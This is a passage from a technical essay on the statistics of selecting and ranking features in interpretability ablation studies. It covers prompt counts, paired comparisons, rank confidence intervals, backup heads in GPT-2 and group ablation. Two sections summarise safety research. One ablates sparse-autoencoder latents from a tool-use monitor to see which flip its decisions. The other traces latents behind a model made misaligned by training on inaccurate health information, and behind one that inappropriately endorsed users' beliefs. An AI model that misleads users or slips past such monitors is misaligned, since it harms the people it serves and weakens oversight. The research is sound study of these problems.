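With standard deviations of 0.1 and z = 1.96 (the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level), a gap of 0.02 needs about 190 prompts. A gap of 0.005 needs about 3,070, because dividing the gap by four multiplies the number of prompts by 16.

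With 190 prompts, the averages put the two features in the right order 97.5% of the time, compared with 62% for five prompts. Showing that the order is right takes more prompts, because with 190 the observed difference will be smaller than the true gap, and so miss the threshold, about half the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a version of the formula that allows for this. Detecting the gap 80% of the time raises z from 1.96 to 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, which roughly doubles the requirement to 390 prompts.

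The formula also works for mean ranks, with each feature's ranks in place of its scores. For sparse autoencoder latents, the required number of prompts can then be very large. Suppose one latent scores 0.20 and ranks 5th whenever it is active, another scores 0.15 and ranks 15th, and each is inactive on its own random 10% of prompts. In a dictionary of 10,000 latents, an inactive latent ranks around 5,000th. Separating the two takes about 11 prompts by mean score but about 213,000 by mean rank. Median ranks avoid this problem.

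### Using the same prompts

If both features are measured on the same prompts, their scores usually rise and fall together to some extent, and the shared variation cancels in the difference. With a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

n = (z / gap)² × (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

A correlation of 0.8 cuts the 190 prompts to about 40, and the 3,070 to about 610. An ordinary sweep already ablates every feature on the same prompts, so this reduction requires no extra ablations. The researcher only has to calculate the standard error from the difference between the two features' effects on each prompt, instead of combining their separate standard errors.

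How many prompts pairing saves depends on the two components being compared. Two attention heads that both matter more on uncertain prompts will have positively correlated scores. Two latents that are active on different texts will have a correlation near zero, so pairing hardly helps. A supporter and a suppressor may have negatively correlated scores, but their effects usually differ enough that this doesn't matter.

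Evaluations of language models raise the same issue, with models in place of features and test questions in place of prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models is usually close to the variance of one model's score. That is what a correlation of 0.5 would give, and it halves the number of questions needed. (Miller's worked example says that a correlation of 0.5 saves only a third, but Miller's own formula gives a half. The example's recommended 969 questions should therefore be about 727.)

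All these calculations assume independent prompts. Prompts that share a template or a source text partly repeat each other, and Miller shows how to correct the standard error for such clusters. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one, so the questions were about as informative as 1,030 independent ones. Generating 1,000 prompts from ten templates would probably cause a similar loss of information if the effects differ between templates.

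### The gap at the cutoff

For the top k to be correct, every feature that belongs in it must have a higher average effect than every feature that doesn't. The features ranked k and k + 1 are the closest pair across the cutoff, so the gap between them largely determines how many prompts are needed. A wide lead for the first feature does not make tenth place easier to settle.

These gaps shrink quickly further down the list. The table assumes 10,000 features whose true effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise is the same as before, with a correlation of 0.8 between features.

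| Cutoff | Average gap at the cutoff | Prompts needed for that gap |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.025 | 25 |
| Top 10 | 0.0030 | 1,700 |
| Top 100 | 0.00037 | 110,000 |

Real effects probably have heavier tails, which would widen the gaps near the top. But many features near the cutoff for a list of 100 will usually have nearly equal effects, and no realistic number of prompts will determine exactly which of them belong on the list. This may also partly explain why circuits from different bootstrap samples overlap only moderately.

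A stable selection needs fewer prompts if the cutoff falls in a large gap between effects. If the seventh feature has an effect of 0.09 and the eighth 0.05, establishing the top seven takes far fewer prompts than establishing the top ten. Researchers should choose the cutoff using separate prompts, since noise also creates gaps. Another option is to accept any feature whose effect is within, say, 0.02 of the cutoff. About 40 prompts would then be enough for a typical pair, and the remaining mistakes would hardly matter.

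### More prompts or more repeats

Some scores vary even on a fixed prompt, because the researcher replaces the feature's activation with its value on a randomly chosen prompt or samples the model's answer. If σₚ² is the variance between prompts, σᵣ² is the variance between repeats on one prompt, and the researcher runs K repeats on each of N prompts, the variance of the average is

(σₚ² + σᵣ² / K) / N

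More prompts reduce both parts, while more repeats reduce only the second. The table shows three ways to divide 200 ablated runs, with σₚ² = 0.006 and σᵣ² = 0.004.

| Prompts | Repeats per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.025 |

One repeat per prompt is always best if a new prompt uses no more of the budget than another repeat. If a new prompt uses c times as much, the best number of repeats per prompt is √(c × σᵣ²/σₚ²). With these variances, that is about six repeats for a handwritten prompt that uses as much of the budget as 50 repeats.

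Repeats are also useful when the supply of prompts is fixed. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, and found that the standard error from sampling answers was about six times the standard error from the choice of tasks. Averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter. There is little reason to repeat zero or mean ablation scored by a token's probability or logit, because these measurements have almost no repeat noise.

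*Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* (Merrick, 2019) is an early treatment of both kinds of noise. It measures how much a model's error grows when random values from the dataset replace one input variable, and gives two confidence intervals. One treats the data as fixed and covers only the random replacements, so it shows whether new replacements would give a similar result on the same data. The other covers the whole distribution the data came from, so a researcher needs this one to generalise to new prompts.

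Merrick calculates the wider interval from all N × K changes as if they were independent. This works with one repeat per prompt, but with more repeats the interval is too narrow because changes measured on the same prompt are correlated. In the example above, with 40 prompts and five repeats, this method would give a standard error of 0.007 instead of 0.013. Miller warns against such pooling and recommends averaging the repeats for each prompt and calculating the standard error from those averages.

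### Confidence intervals for ranks

The sample-size formula covers one pair of features at a time, but a list of features contains many pairs. *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2024) combines comparisons of all the pairs into a confidence interval for each feature's true rank, the rank it would have with unlimited data.

The method starts with a table of scores that has one row per observation (a prompt, in an ablation study) and one column per feature. It runs a paired t-test in each direction for every pair of features, then raises the p-values to account for the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false result at or below 5%. If rank 1 is the most positive, a feature's best possible rank is one plus the number of features significantly above it, and its worst is the total number of features minus the number significantly below it. For example, if 3 of 20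 features are significantly above a feature and 12 are significantly below, its true rank is between 4th and 8th.

There is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals are right at once, so a researcher can take every feature whose interval reaches the top ten and be 95% confident that the list includes the whole true top ten. The list may be much longer than ten, which shows that the data can't support a shorter one.

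For a model of bicycle rentals, Neuhof and Benjamini repeatedly drew samples of 50 observations. One ranking of the variables appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and another, which placed the month and working-day variables differently, appeared in 29.1%. The intervals for the variables' ranks were wide with 50 observations and much narrower with 1,000. In a larger model with 118 variables, 31 had an importance of exactly zero, and each had an interval covering all of the bottom 31 places. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest filtering out such variables before ranking the rest.

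The method is conservative, in that all its intervals were correct nearly 100% of the time in most simulations, although the target was 90%. With 10,000 features there are about 100 million one-sided tests, so the strictest threshold rises from 1.96 to about 6.1 standard errors. This multiplies the number of prompts needed by about ten, from 40 to 370 in the paired example. With only ten prompts, the t-test's threshold would be about 26 standard errors, so the method would separate almost no features.

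It can also be too lenient. Neuhof and Benjamini found that the intervals can fail when scores have extremely long tails, as the scores of rarely active latents often do.

### Testing the top k

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, avoid most of this penalty by testing only the top of the list. To test whether the highest-scoring feature has the largest true effect, they compare it with every other feature. An ordinary one-sided test would be too lenient because the researcher chose the feature for its high score. Their p-value accounts for this choice. It is the probability, if the two true effects were equal, of a lead at least as large as the one observed, given that the feature ranked first. The feature passes only if every comparison's p-value is below the chosen error rate, so the test needs no further correction for the number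 of features.

The closest competitor is usually the runner-up, and the test then amounts to an ordinary two-sided comparison of the top two. Suppose they average 0.30 and 0.25, each with a standard error of 0.02. The lead is 1.77 standard errors of the difference, which gives a p-value of 0.077, so the researcher can't confirm the winner at the 5% level.

Goldwasser and Hooker build two procedures from this test. To check the order of the top features, they test the first against all those below it, then the second against all those below it, and so on until a test fails. The number of successful tests is the number of places they can confirm. To check which features belong in the top k, regardless of order, they fix k in advance and test each selected feature against each unselected one. All of these tests must succeed, but near-ties within the top k don't matter.

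Goldwasser and Hooker tried the procedures on Shapley values (the basis of SHAP), which measure how much each input variable contributed to a single prediction. Computing exact Shapley values requires every subset of the variables, so in practice researchers sample subsets at random, which adds noise. Goldwasser and Hooker used neural networks trained on five datasets with 12 to 30 variables each, explained 30 predictions per dataset, and repeated each explanation 50 times. The share of repetitions with a false confirmation never exceeded the chosen error rate.

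For more than a quarter of the inputs in German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 variables, the procedures could not confirm even the top variable at the 5% level. The median number of confirmed places in the ranking was one, rising to two when the allowed error rate was 20%. Each explanation used about 2,090 sampled subsets, so a tiny sample was not the problem. The procedure for confirming places still tended to confirm more of them than Neuhof and Benjamini's method.

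### Adding data where it is needed

Measuring every feature equally wastes effort on those far from the cutoff. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore also propose two ways to keep sampling until the top k is clear.

Rerunning an ordinary test after each batch of data and stopping at the first success raises the false-positive rate, because every extra look is another chance for a false positive. One method instead uses a sequential probability ratio test, which is designed for repeated looks. It compares how likely the data are if the leading feature is truly ahead with how likely they are if it isn't, and stops when the ratio is high enough. For a 10% false-positive rate and a 20% false-negative rate, the ratio has to reach 8. At those error rates, the method could not reliably confirm the order of the top five features on any of the five datasets within 50,000 samples.

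The other method works on the pair of features that the test failed to separate. It puts their observed gap and variances into n = (z / gap)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) to estimate how many samples would separate them. It then discards the old data for those two features, draws new samples and tests again. In one prediction from a census dataset, the top feature ranked first by such a wide margin that it needed only its initial 100 samples. Most of the extra sampling went to features near the cutoff or with unusually noisy scores. For the same total number of samples, this gave more stable rankings than sampling all the features equally.

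Discarding the old data makes each test valid by itself, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of a false success. If two features were exactly tied, five independent tests at the 5% level would have a 23% chance of producing at least one. The observed error rates stayed within their limits, but Goldwasser and Hooker counted only inputs for which the method succeeded in at least 90% of runs, which probably excluded many near-ties.

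They also suggest giving noisier features more samples, in proportion to their variances, and leave the best division as an open problem. For a single pair, dividing samples in proportion to the variances needs the same total as dividing them equally. Dividing them in proportion to the standard deviations needs the fewest samples, a standard result in survey sampling. If the standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.1 and the gap is 0.02, that division takes about 860 samples in total, and either of the others takes about 960.

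### Thousands of correlated features

The tests in Goldwasser and Hooker assume that the scores are independent, normally distributed and unbiased, with known variances. Ablation scores can violate all four assumptions.

Feature scores measured on the same prompts are not independent. A test that assumes independence is usually too strict for two positively correlated features, because it ignores the variance that pairing removes, and it can be too lenient for negatively correlated ones. Goldwasser and Hooker considered a version that allows for correlation, but it requires the features' true order to stay the same after adjusting for the other features' observed scores. They point out that this condition can easily fail and is impossible to check. Their error rates stayed within the limits for one method with mildly correlated scores, but they tested it on at most 30 variables.

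Their adaptive method also works best when each feature has its own samples, which means giving up paired comparisons on the same prompts. In the earlier example, comparing the two features would take about 380 ablated runs with separate prompts, but only about 80 with shared prompts. For a sweep, it is probably better to add shared prompts for all the features near the cutoff and use paired differences.

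Assuming normality is a serious problem for rare latents. A latent that is active on 2% of prompts has a 45% chance of being inactive on all 40 prompts in a sample. Its average effect and estimated variance would then both be zero, and the formula would imply that it has no effect and was measured without error. A researcher studying rare latents has to choose prompts that activate them, then adjust for how often such prompts occur. Adding prompts also doesn't remove bias, such as the recurring errors of attribution patching.

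A confirmed winner only has to beat its closest competitor, so a larger dictionary makes the test harder mainly by putting more features near the cutoff.

Goldwasser and Hooker rank variables by absolute value in their experiments, so their lists don't separate supporters from suppressors. To confirm both ends of a signed list, a researcher could run the test for the top k, then reverse all the signs and run it again for the bottom k. Allowing a 2.5% error rate at each end keeps the total at 5%. This raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.24 standard errors, so the test needs about 30% more prompts. The intervals from Neuhof and Benjamini cover both ends without this adjustment because they hold for every feature at once.

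A test for both ends should also compare the selected features with zero. Otherwise the bottom ten might all be weak supporters. If a model has only three suppressors, no amount of data will confirm a bottom ten, because the other seven features are tied at zero. It is better to select however many features the test can confirm at each end.

### Ten test cases

Small samples also cause problems after selection, when a researcher checks whether the chosen features matter. *Beyond the Black Box*, published in May 2026, tested its tool-use monitor on ten held-out steps per model. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals for the underlying rate at which removing the latents flips the monitor's decision.

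| Monitor | Latents removed | Decisions flipped | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | Top 5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-OSS | Top 10 | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% |
| GPT-OSS | Top 20 | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% |
| Gemma | Top 50 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Gemma | Top 100 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Gemma | Top 200 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

The paper concludes that the GPT-OSS monitor relies on a concentrated signal and the Gemma monitor on a more spread-out one. The flips alone don't establish this, since even the difference between 4 flips out of 10 and 0 out of 10 has a two-sided p-value of 0.09. The average changes in probability support the conclusion better, because the change for GPT-OSS's top 10 latents was about 14 times the change for Gemma's top 50, and removing random latents had negligible effects. The test would have needed about 90 steps to estimate a flip rate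 near 40% to within 10 percentage points.

The ablation removes latents from the monitor's input and reruns the monitor, so it shows which latents the monitor uses to predict a tool call. Even with more steps, it wouldn't show which latents cause the model to make one. The paper leaves that question to future work.

### Screening, then testing

With millions of latents, even 40 real ablations per latent are too many. The usual solution is to score every latent with a fast method, keep the highest-scoring ones, and use a slower method to test only those.

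Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, did this at OpenAI with dictionaries of typically about 2 million latents. They studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of answers, one misaligned and one acceptable, to the same prompt within each pair. For every latent, they used gradients to estimate how much it raised the probability of each answer, subtracted the acceptable answer's estimate from the misaligned one's, and averaged over the pairs. Here too, pairing cancels out anything that affects both answers equally.

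They kept the 100 latents with the largest differences and tested each one by steering. They suppressed it in the misaligned model or amplified it in a separate, well-behaved model, then sampled new answers and had GPT-5 grade them. Many of the 100 had effects outside the typical range for steering with random latents. They also steered with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models, and found fewer effective latents and a smaller average effect.

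A second case, using 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately, gave similar results. The same latent, associated with provocative and extreme language, came first in both screens. It was also the strongest in the steering tests, raising misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%.

The random baseline is needed because steering with almost any latent can disturb a model. If the typical range covers 95% of random latents, about five in 100 useless latents would still fall outside it by chance. The steering test also protects against errors in the gradient estimates and, because it uses new answers, against overestimation from selection.

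It can't show how many useful latents the screen missed. If just one latent in a thousand could steer the model, the dictionary would contain about 2,000 such latents, but the screen kept only 100. The screen also kept only latents that favoured the misaligned answers, so finding those that suppress misalignment would require a second list from the other end of the ranking.

A screen only needs to keep the important features, not rank them correctly, but it can still use too few prompts. Suppose 10,000 uninfluential features have scores with a standard deviation of 0.1. A researcher wants to keep 95% of features with an effect of 0.05, and uses 1,000 new prompts to test each feature that passes the screen.

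| Prompts in the screen | Uninfluential features that pass | Total ablated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,770 | 3.0 million |
| 50 | 290 | 0.8 million |
| 100 | 4 | 1.0 million |

Testing all 10,000 features on 1,000 prompts would take 10 million runs. The 20-prompt screen takes the most runs of these screens because so many useless features pass it, but even it needs less than a third of that total.

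### Stable averages can hide unstable lists

Getting the same average over all the features when a measurement is repeated is little evidence that the selection is stable, though researchers sometimes check measurements this way. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrated this for interpretability scores. For these scores, one language model describes what a latent responds to, and another measures how well the description predicts the latent's activity. The scores measure how good a description is, not how much a latent affects the output, but researchers use them to pick latents in the same way.

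Across four collections of text, the average score on one common measure stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 for latents in the small model Pythia-160M, but the lists of top latents were much less stable. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new example texts from the same collection, the old and new top-10 and top-20 lists overlapped about as much as random lists would, or less, on three of the four measures. Rewording the descriptions made little difference on most measures, so the instability came mainly from the choice of examples.

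The average is stable because it combines the scores of about 250 latents. If each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average has a standard error of 0.013, but each individual score remains just as noisy.

van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement with new examples and checking that the top lists overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict. That is a very low bar for short lists. Two random top tens from 250 latents have an average Jaccard index of about 0.02, so a pair of lists can pass with an index of 0.04, which corresponds to less than one shared latent on average.

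Their other check is more informative. It estimates the share r of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents, and they treat 0.75 as good. Averaging m independent draws raises this share to

m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

For the measure with the stable average, r was 0.18 in Pythia-160M and 0.07 in the larger Apertus-8B. Reaching 0.75 would take about 14 draws in the smaller model and 40 in the larger one. On two of the other measures, r was about zero in both models, so the experiment found no lasting differences between latents that more draws could reveal.

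## Ablating features singly and in groups

Ablating features one at a time can miss features that the model uses. If either of two features is enough to produce an output, ablating one changes nothing because the other still produces it, but ablating both destroys the output. Each feature's true effect when ablated alone is zero on every prompt, so both look uninfluential in any ranking or average. Adding prompts makes the estimate of each effect more precise, and ranking limits the influence of odd prompts, but neither fixes this problem.

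The part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't explain is the interaction:

joint effect of A and B = effect of A + effect of B + interaction

If the output has a value of 1, ablating both features in the redundant pair has an effect of 1 = 0 + 0 + 1, where the last term is the interaction between them. When an output needs both features, ablating either one removes it, so 1 = 1 + 1 − 1, and adding the separate effects counts the same output twice. Three features have an interaction for each pair and another for the trio. Measuring every interaction among 20 features would require about a million different ablations.

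### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In the name task, three attention heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When a researcher ablates those three, eight other heads, called backup name movers, take over much of the copying. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how far ablation lowered the logit difference from 2.57, its value in the intact model.

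| Heads ablated | Sum of separate effects | Effect of ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

A researcher who checked only the three name movers for interactions (the first row) would find almost none, and would conclude that they supply about a tenth of the logit difference. But their direct contributions to it total 2.52. When Gong and colleagues ablated them, the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the model's other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39. The second increase is slightly larger than the first, so the eight documented backups account for only part of the compensation. Some of the rest may come from suppressing heads that act less strongly against a name when fewer heads promote it.

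Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by starting with a primary set of heads that the researcher already considers important. They measure the ablation effect of each remaining head twice, once with the primary set intact and once with it ablated, and score the head by how much its effect grows. A backup has a small effect the first time and a larger one the second. A head with the same effect in both conditions scores zero. Scoring the 141 candidate heads this way takes about twice as many runs as an ordinary sweep.

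They measure an effect's size by how unevenly the ablation shifts the logits of different tokens, weighting each token by its original probability. For small changes, this is about twice the KL divergence. The measure can be computed without knowing the correct answer, but it is unsigned, so a head that becomes a stronger suppressor also gets a high score.

The second measurement is necessary because a dormant backup can look like a useless head. Suppose the output is q + (1 − q)b, where b is the backup's activation and q is 1 with the name movers intact and 0 with them ablated. While q is 1, changing b has no effect on the output, and the gradient with respect to b is zero, so attribution patching misses the backup too. When q is 0, the output is b. No score computed for one head at a time in the intact model can distinguish this backup from a head with no role.

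Gong and colleagues report each method's ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head scores higher than a randomly chosen non-backup head. Guessing gives 0.5. They repeat the comparison with four kinds of replacement value.

| Replacement value | Single ablation | Co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Value from a random prompt and position | 0.691 | 0.961 |
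| Random draw with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

With zero ablation, none of the eight backups reached the top 20 under single ablation. Co-ablation put about six in its top 20 but only four in its top eight, so a list of eight would still miss half of them. Measuring effects only after ablating the name movers gave an AUC of 0.758, because that list also includes heads that already mattered before the name movers were ablated. Taking the same before-and-after difference with a refined form of attribution patching gave 0.938, so this version, which takes less compute, works almost as well.

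The result depends on the primary set. Using three other heads whose ablation did about as much damage gave an AUC of around 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Using only one of the three name movers still gave 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to all three lowered the AUC to 0.74, so it is better to start with a few confident choices than with a long, doubtful list.

This result calls for caution because researchers have labelled backups only in this one circuit, and they originally found them by ablating the name movers, which is close to the method under test. Gong and colleagues partly address the similarity between the methods with a second reference set, built without ablating any name movers. Co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set and single ablation scored 0.444, but the set has only five heads, three of them already on the first list. They also tested four groups of heads with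 three prompt formats each, and measured how much each remaining head compensated. These measurements had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the co-ablation scores. Outside the name task, co-ablation looks more useful for finding candidates than for ranking them reliably.

### Measuring many features in each run

Ablating features in groups can also reduce noise. Imagine 100 features whose effects add up, a budget of 1,000 runs, and random noise with variance σ² in each run. Ablating the features singly gives ten runs per feature and a variance of σ²/10 = 0.1σ². (This leaves out noise in the intact measurement, which shifts every score equally.)

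The researcher could instead ablate a random half of the features in every run. Each feature is then intact in about 500 runs and ablated in about 500, and the difference between the two averages estimates its effect with a variance of

σ²/500 + σ²/500 = 0.004σ²

That is 25 times smaller, because every run provides information about all 100 features. Single ablation would need 25,000 runs to match it. The other 99 features change from run to run, which adds noise to the simple difference, but a regression on all 100 features removes nearly all of that noise.

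Ablating features in groups reduces only the error from noise that doesn't grow with the number of ablated features, such as the randomness of a sampled answer. If each run checks whether one sampled answer is right and σ is 0.5, the standard error falls from 0.16 to 0.03.

Variation between prompts instead favors ablating features singly. Suppose each feature's effect varies independently from prompt to prompt with variance v, and every run uses a new prompt and subtracts the intact model's score on that prompt. Each run then includes one such variation for every feature it ablates, or 50 for a half-group. The resulting variance is 0.1v for single ablation and 0.2v for random half-groups. Almost all the noise in scores based on a token's probability or logit is of this kind, so group designs are mainly useful for studies that sample whole answers.

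The effects of ablating different features also may not add up. In that case, a group design estimates a feature's average effect over many partly ablated models, which can be far from its effect in the intact model. The table shows the average scores for two invented cases, each with an output of 1.

| Share of features ablated in each run | Noise variance | One of two redundant features | One of ten features that are all necessary |
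|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (one feature) | 0.1σ² | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.011σ² | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.004σ² | 0.50 | 0.002 |

Ablating half the features at a time reveals the redundant ones, because each one's partner is also ablated in half of the runs. But it almost completely hides the ten necessary features, because in all but one run in 512, at least one of the other nine is also ablated and the output is already lost. Ablating 10% at a time is a reasonable compromise, since it detects both kinds and has a ninth of the noise variance of single ablation.

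Two features that are both necessary would each score 0.50 in half-groups, as would two redundant ones. The researcher can distinguish these cases by comparing the averages of four sets of runs. Of the 1,000 runs, about 250 ablate both features, 250 ablate neither, 250 ablate only the first, and 250 ablate only the second.

Heavy ablation also takes the model far from its normal operation. Removing 50 latents from a large model may be harmless enough, but removing half of all its components usually isn't, as the low scores of random circuits in *MIB* suggest. It is therefore better to draw half-groups from a shortlist of candidates and leave the rest of the model intact.

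### Why equal weights protect the order

A theorem about training data also supports averaging over groups. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) studied how to value individual training examples when training is random, so that two models trained on the same data differ in accuracy. Their training examples correspond to features, and accuracy to the output measure.

Leave-one-out, the counterpart of single ablation, values an example by how much accuracy falls when the researcher trains without it. The Banzhaf value instead averages the example's contribution over every possible subset S of the other n − 1 examples:

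Bᵢ = [sum over S of (U(S with i) − U(S))] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

where U is the accuracy of a model trained on that subset. Comparing the average accuracy of random subsets that contain i with that of subsets that don't estimates Bᵢ, which is exactly the half-group design. The Shapley value averages within each subset size first and then across sizes. This gives an individual subset more weight if it is very small or very large, because there are fewer of those.

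Wang and Jia compare these measures by their safety margin. They count two examples as distinguishable if, at every subset size, adding the better one instead of the other raises accuracy by at least τ on average. The safety margin is the smallest amount of noise that could reverse the order of any such pair. They measure noise as the square root of the sum of squared errors in accuracy over all subsets.

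They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any measure in a broad family that includes leave-one-out and the Shapley value. Its margin is 2^(n/2 − 1) times that of leave-one-out, where n is the number of examples. With ten examples, the Banzhaf margin is 16 times the leave-one-out margin, and the Shapley margin is 5.8 times the leave-one-out margin.

The reason is that noise does most harm where the weight is greatest. Leave-one-out compares two examples using only two accuracies, so an error of half the gap in each is enough to produce a tie. With ten examples, the Banzhaf comparison spreads its weight equally over the 512 subsets that contain exactly one of the two. Noise has to shift the accuracies for all of these subsets to produce a tie, which takes √(512/2) = 16 times as much noise in total. Any unequal weighting would leave some subsets where a smaller error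 could do more harm.

Wang and Jia repeated the valuation five times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using different random seeds for training. The average rank correlation between repetitions was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

The theorem is less decisive than the exponential factor suggests. It limits the total noise over all subsets, so an adversary can put all of it on the two accuracies that leave-one-out uses. If the limit applied to each accuracy separately, errors of τ/2 could produce a tie under all three measures. The guarantee also covers the worst possible noise, as Wang and Jia acknowledge, while training noise is not adversarial. An exact Banzhaf value for ten examples takes 1,024 accuracies, while leave-one-out takes 11 and could use the remaining runs for repeats. The factor of 25 in the example with 100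 features is a fairer guide because it holds the number of runs fixed.

A stable order may also be the wrong one for the researcher's purpose. Wang and Jia tested how well each measure found mislabelled examples in 13 datasets. The Banzhaf value beat leave-one-out on 12 of them but was the best of seven measures on only six. On a fraud dataset, the Banzhaf value scored 0.47 and the Shapley value scored 0.65.

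Ablating half of a model's internal features also puts it in a state that its training did not prepare it for, whereas training on half the data produces an ordinary model with less training. The theorem still holds mathematically, but the average may describe a model that no longer works properly.

### Learning scores from whole sets

Instead of averaging over random groups, a researcher can train the scores so that the top-ranked features work well together. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, published such a method in September 2026. It starts every feature's score at zero and repeatedly chooses a random number k of features to keep. Feature i, with score sᵢ, keeps a share αᵢ of its activation:

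αᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ + c))

The method sets c so that the shares add up to k. With three features scoring 2, 0 and −1 and k = 1, the shares are 68%, 22% and 10%. The rest of each activation comes from a corrupted prompt. The method then uses the gradient of the logit difference to raise the scores of the features that are most helpful to keep, given how much of the others is present. After many steps with different values of k, the same scores can be used to select a feature list of any length.

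On the official *MIB* leaderboard, the method had an average performance score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. In a separate comparison that scored whole heads and MLP blocks, it beat single ablation on all 12 combinations of task and model, by 0.92 on average. Arora and colleagues also tried the reverse of single ablation, restoring one component at a time in a corrupted run. This did hardly better than ordering the components at random, as one would expect if the output needs several components at once.

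Selected edges that matched the full model exactly would have a performance score of about 1. A score of 5.6 means that these circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, not that they reproduce the model well.

Because the performance score gives little weight to short lists, Arora and colleagues add a second measure, compactness. Compactness is the share of prompts on which the selected features alone still favour the right answer, averaged so that each doubling of the list's length counts equally. The table gives averages for sparse autoencoder latents in Llama-3.1-8B over eight grammar and arithmetic tasks. Integrated gradients, the comparison method, averages gradients as EAP-IG does.

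| Method | Performance score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Learned scores, every k equally likely | 5.83 | 0.47 |
| Learned scores, small k more likely | 3.73 | 0.58 |

When every k is equally likely, only one training step in 100 keeps fewer than 1% of the latents, so the method is rarely trained to choose short lists. Choosing small k more often fixes this but lowers the performance score. For edges, the standard version scored about 0.83 on compactness, compared with 0.93 for a gradient method. A researcher planning to examine 50 latents should train for lists of about that length and shouldn't expect the leaderboard result to hold for them.

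### Ranking features or choosing a set

The features with the largest individual effects may not form the best set. Suppose features A and B are redundant, so that they supply an output of 1.0 either alone or together, and C independently adds 0.6. Restoring each feature alone gives A and B scores of 1.0 and C a score of 0.6. The top two are A and B, but together they supply only 1.0, while A and C supply 1.6. Ablating each feature alone instead underrates A and B, giving them the same score of zero as a useless feature and ranking C first.

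There may be no single ranking that gives the best set at every length. If feature D supplies 0.7 alone, while E and F supply 1.0 together and nothing separately, the best single feature is D and the best pair is E and F. Matryoshka Attribution can't select both, because each of its sets contains all the shorter ones.

That restriction seems to do little harm in practice. Arora and colleagues used two older methods to learn a separate set of features for each of several sizes. On average, 97% of each smaller set also appeared in the larger ones with one method, and 90% with the other. But these sets may not have been the best possible, because none of the three methods guarantees the best choice and nobody can check all of the roughly 17 trillion ways to choose ten features from 100.

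Whether a redundant feature belongs on the list depends on what the list is for. Reproducing a behaviour with as few features as possible requires only A or B, but removing it requires ablating both. Co-ablation is suited to removing a behaviour, because researchers use it to look for features that take over when the first ones are gone.

Learned scores, like ranks, give only an order, so they also can't replace measured effects. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, because c adjusts to cancel it. The scores therefore have no meaningful zero, and a negative score doesn't identify a suppressor. To find out how much a selected feature matters, and in which direction, the researcher still has to ablate it, first alone and then together with the features that might replace it.
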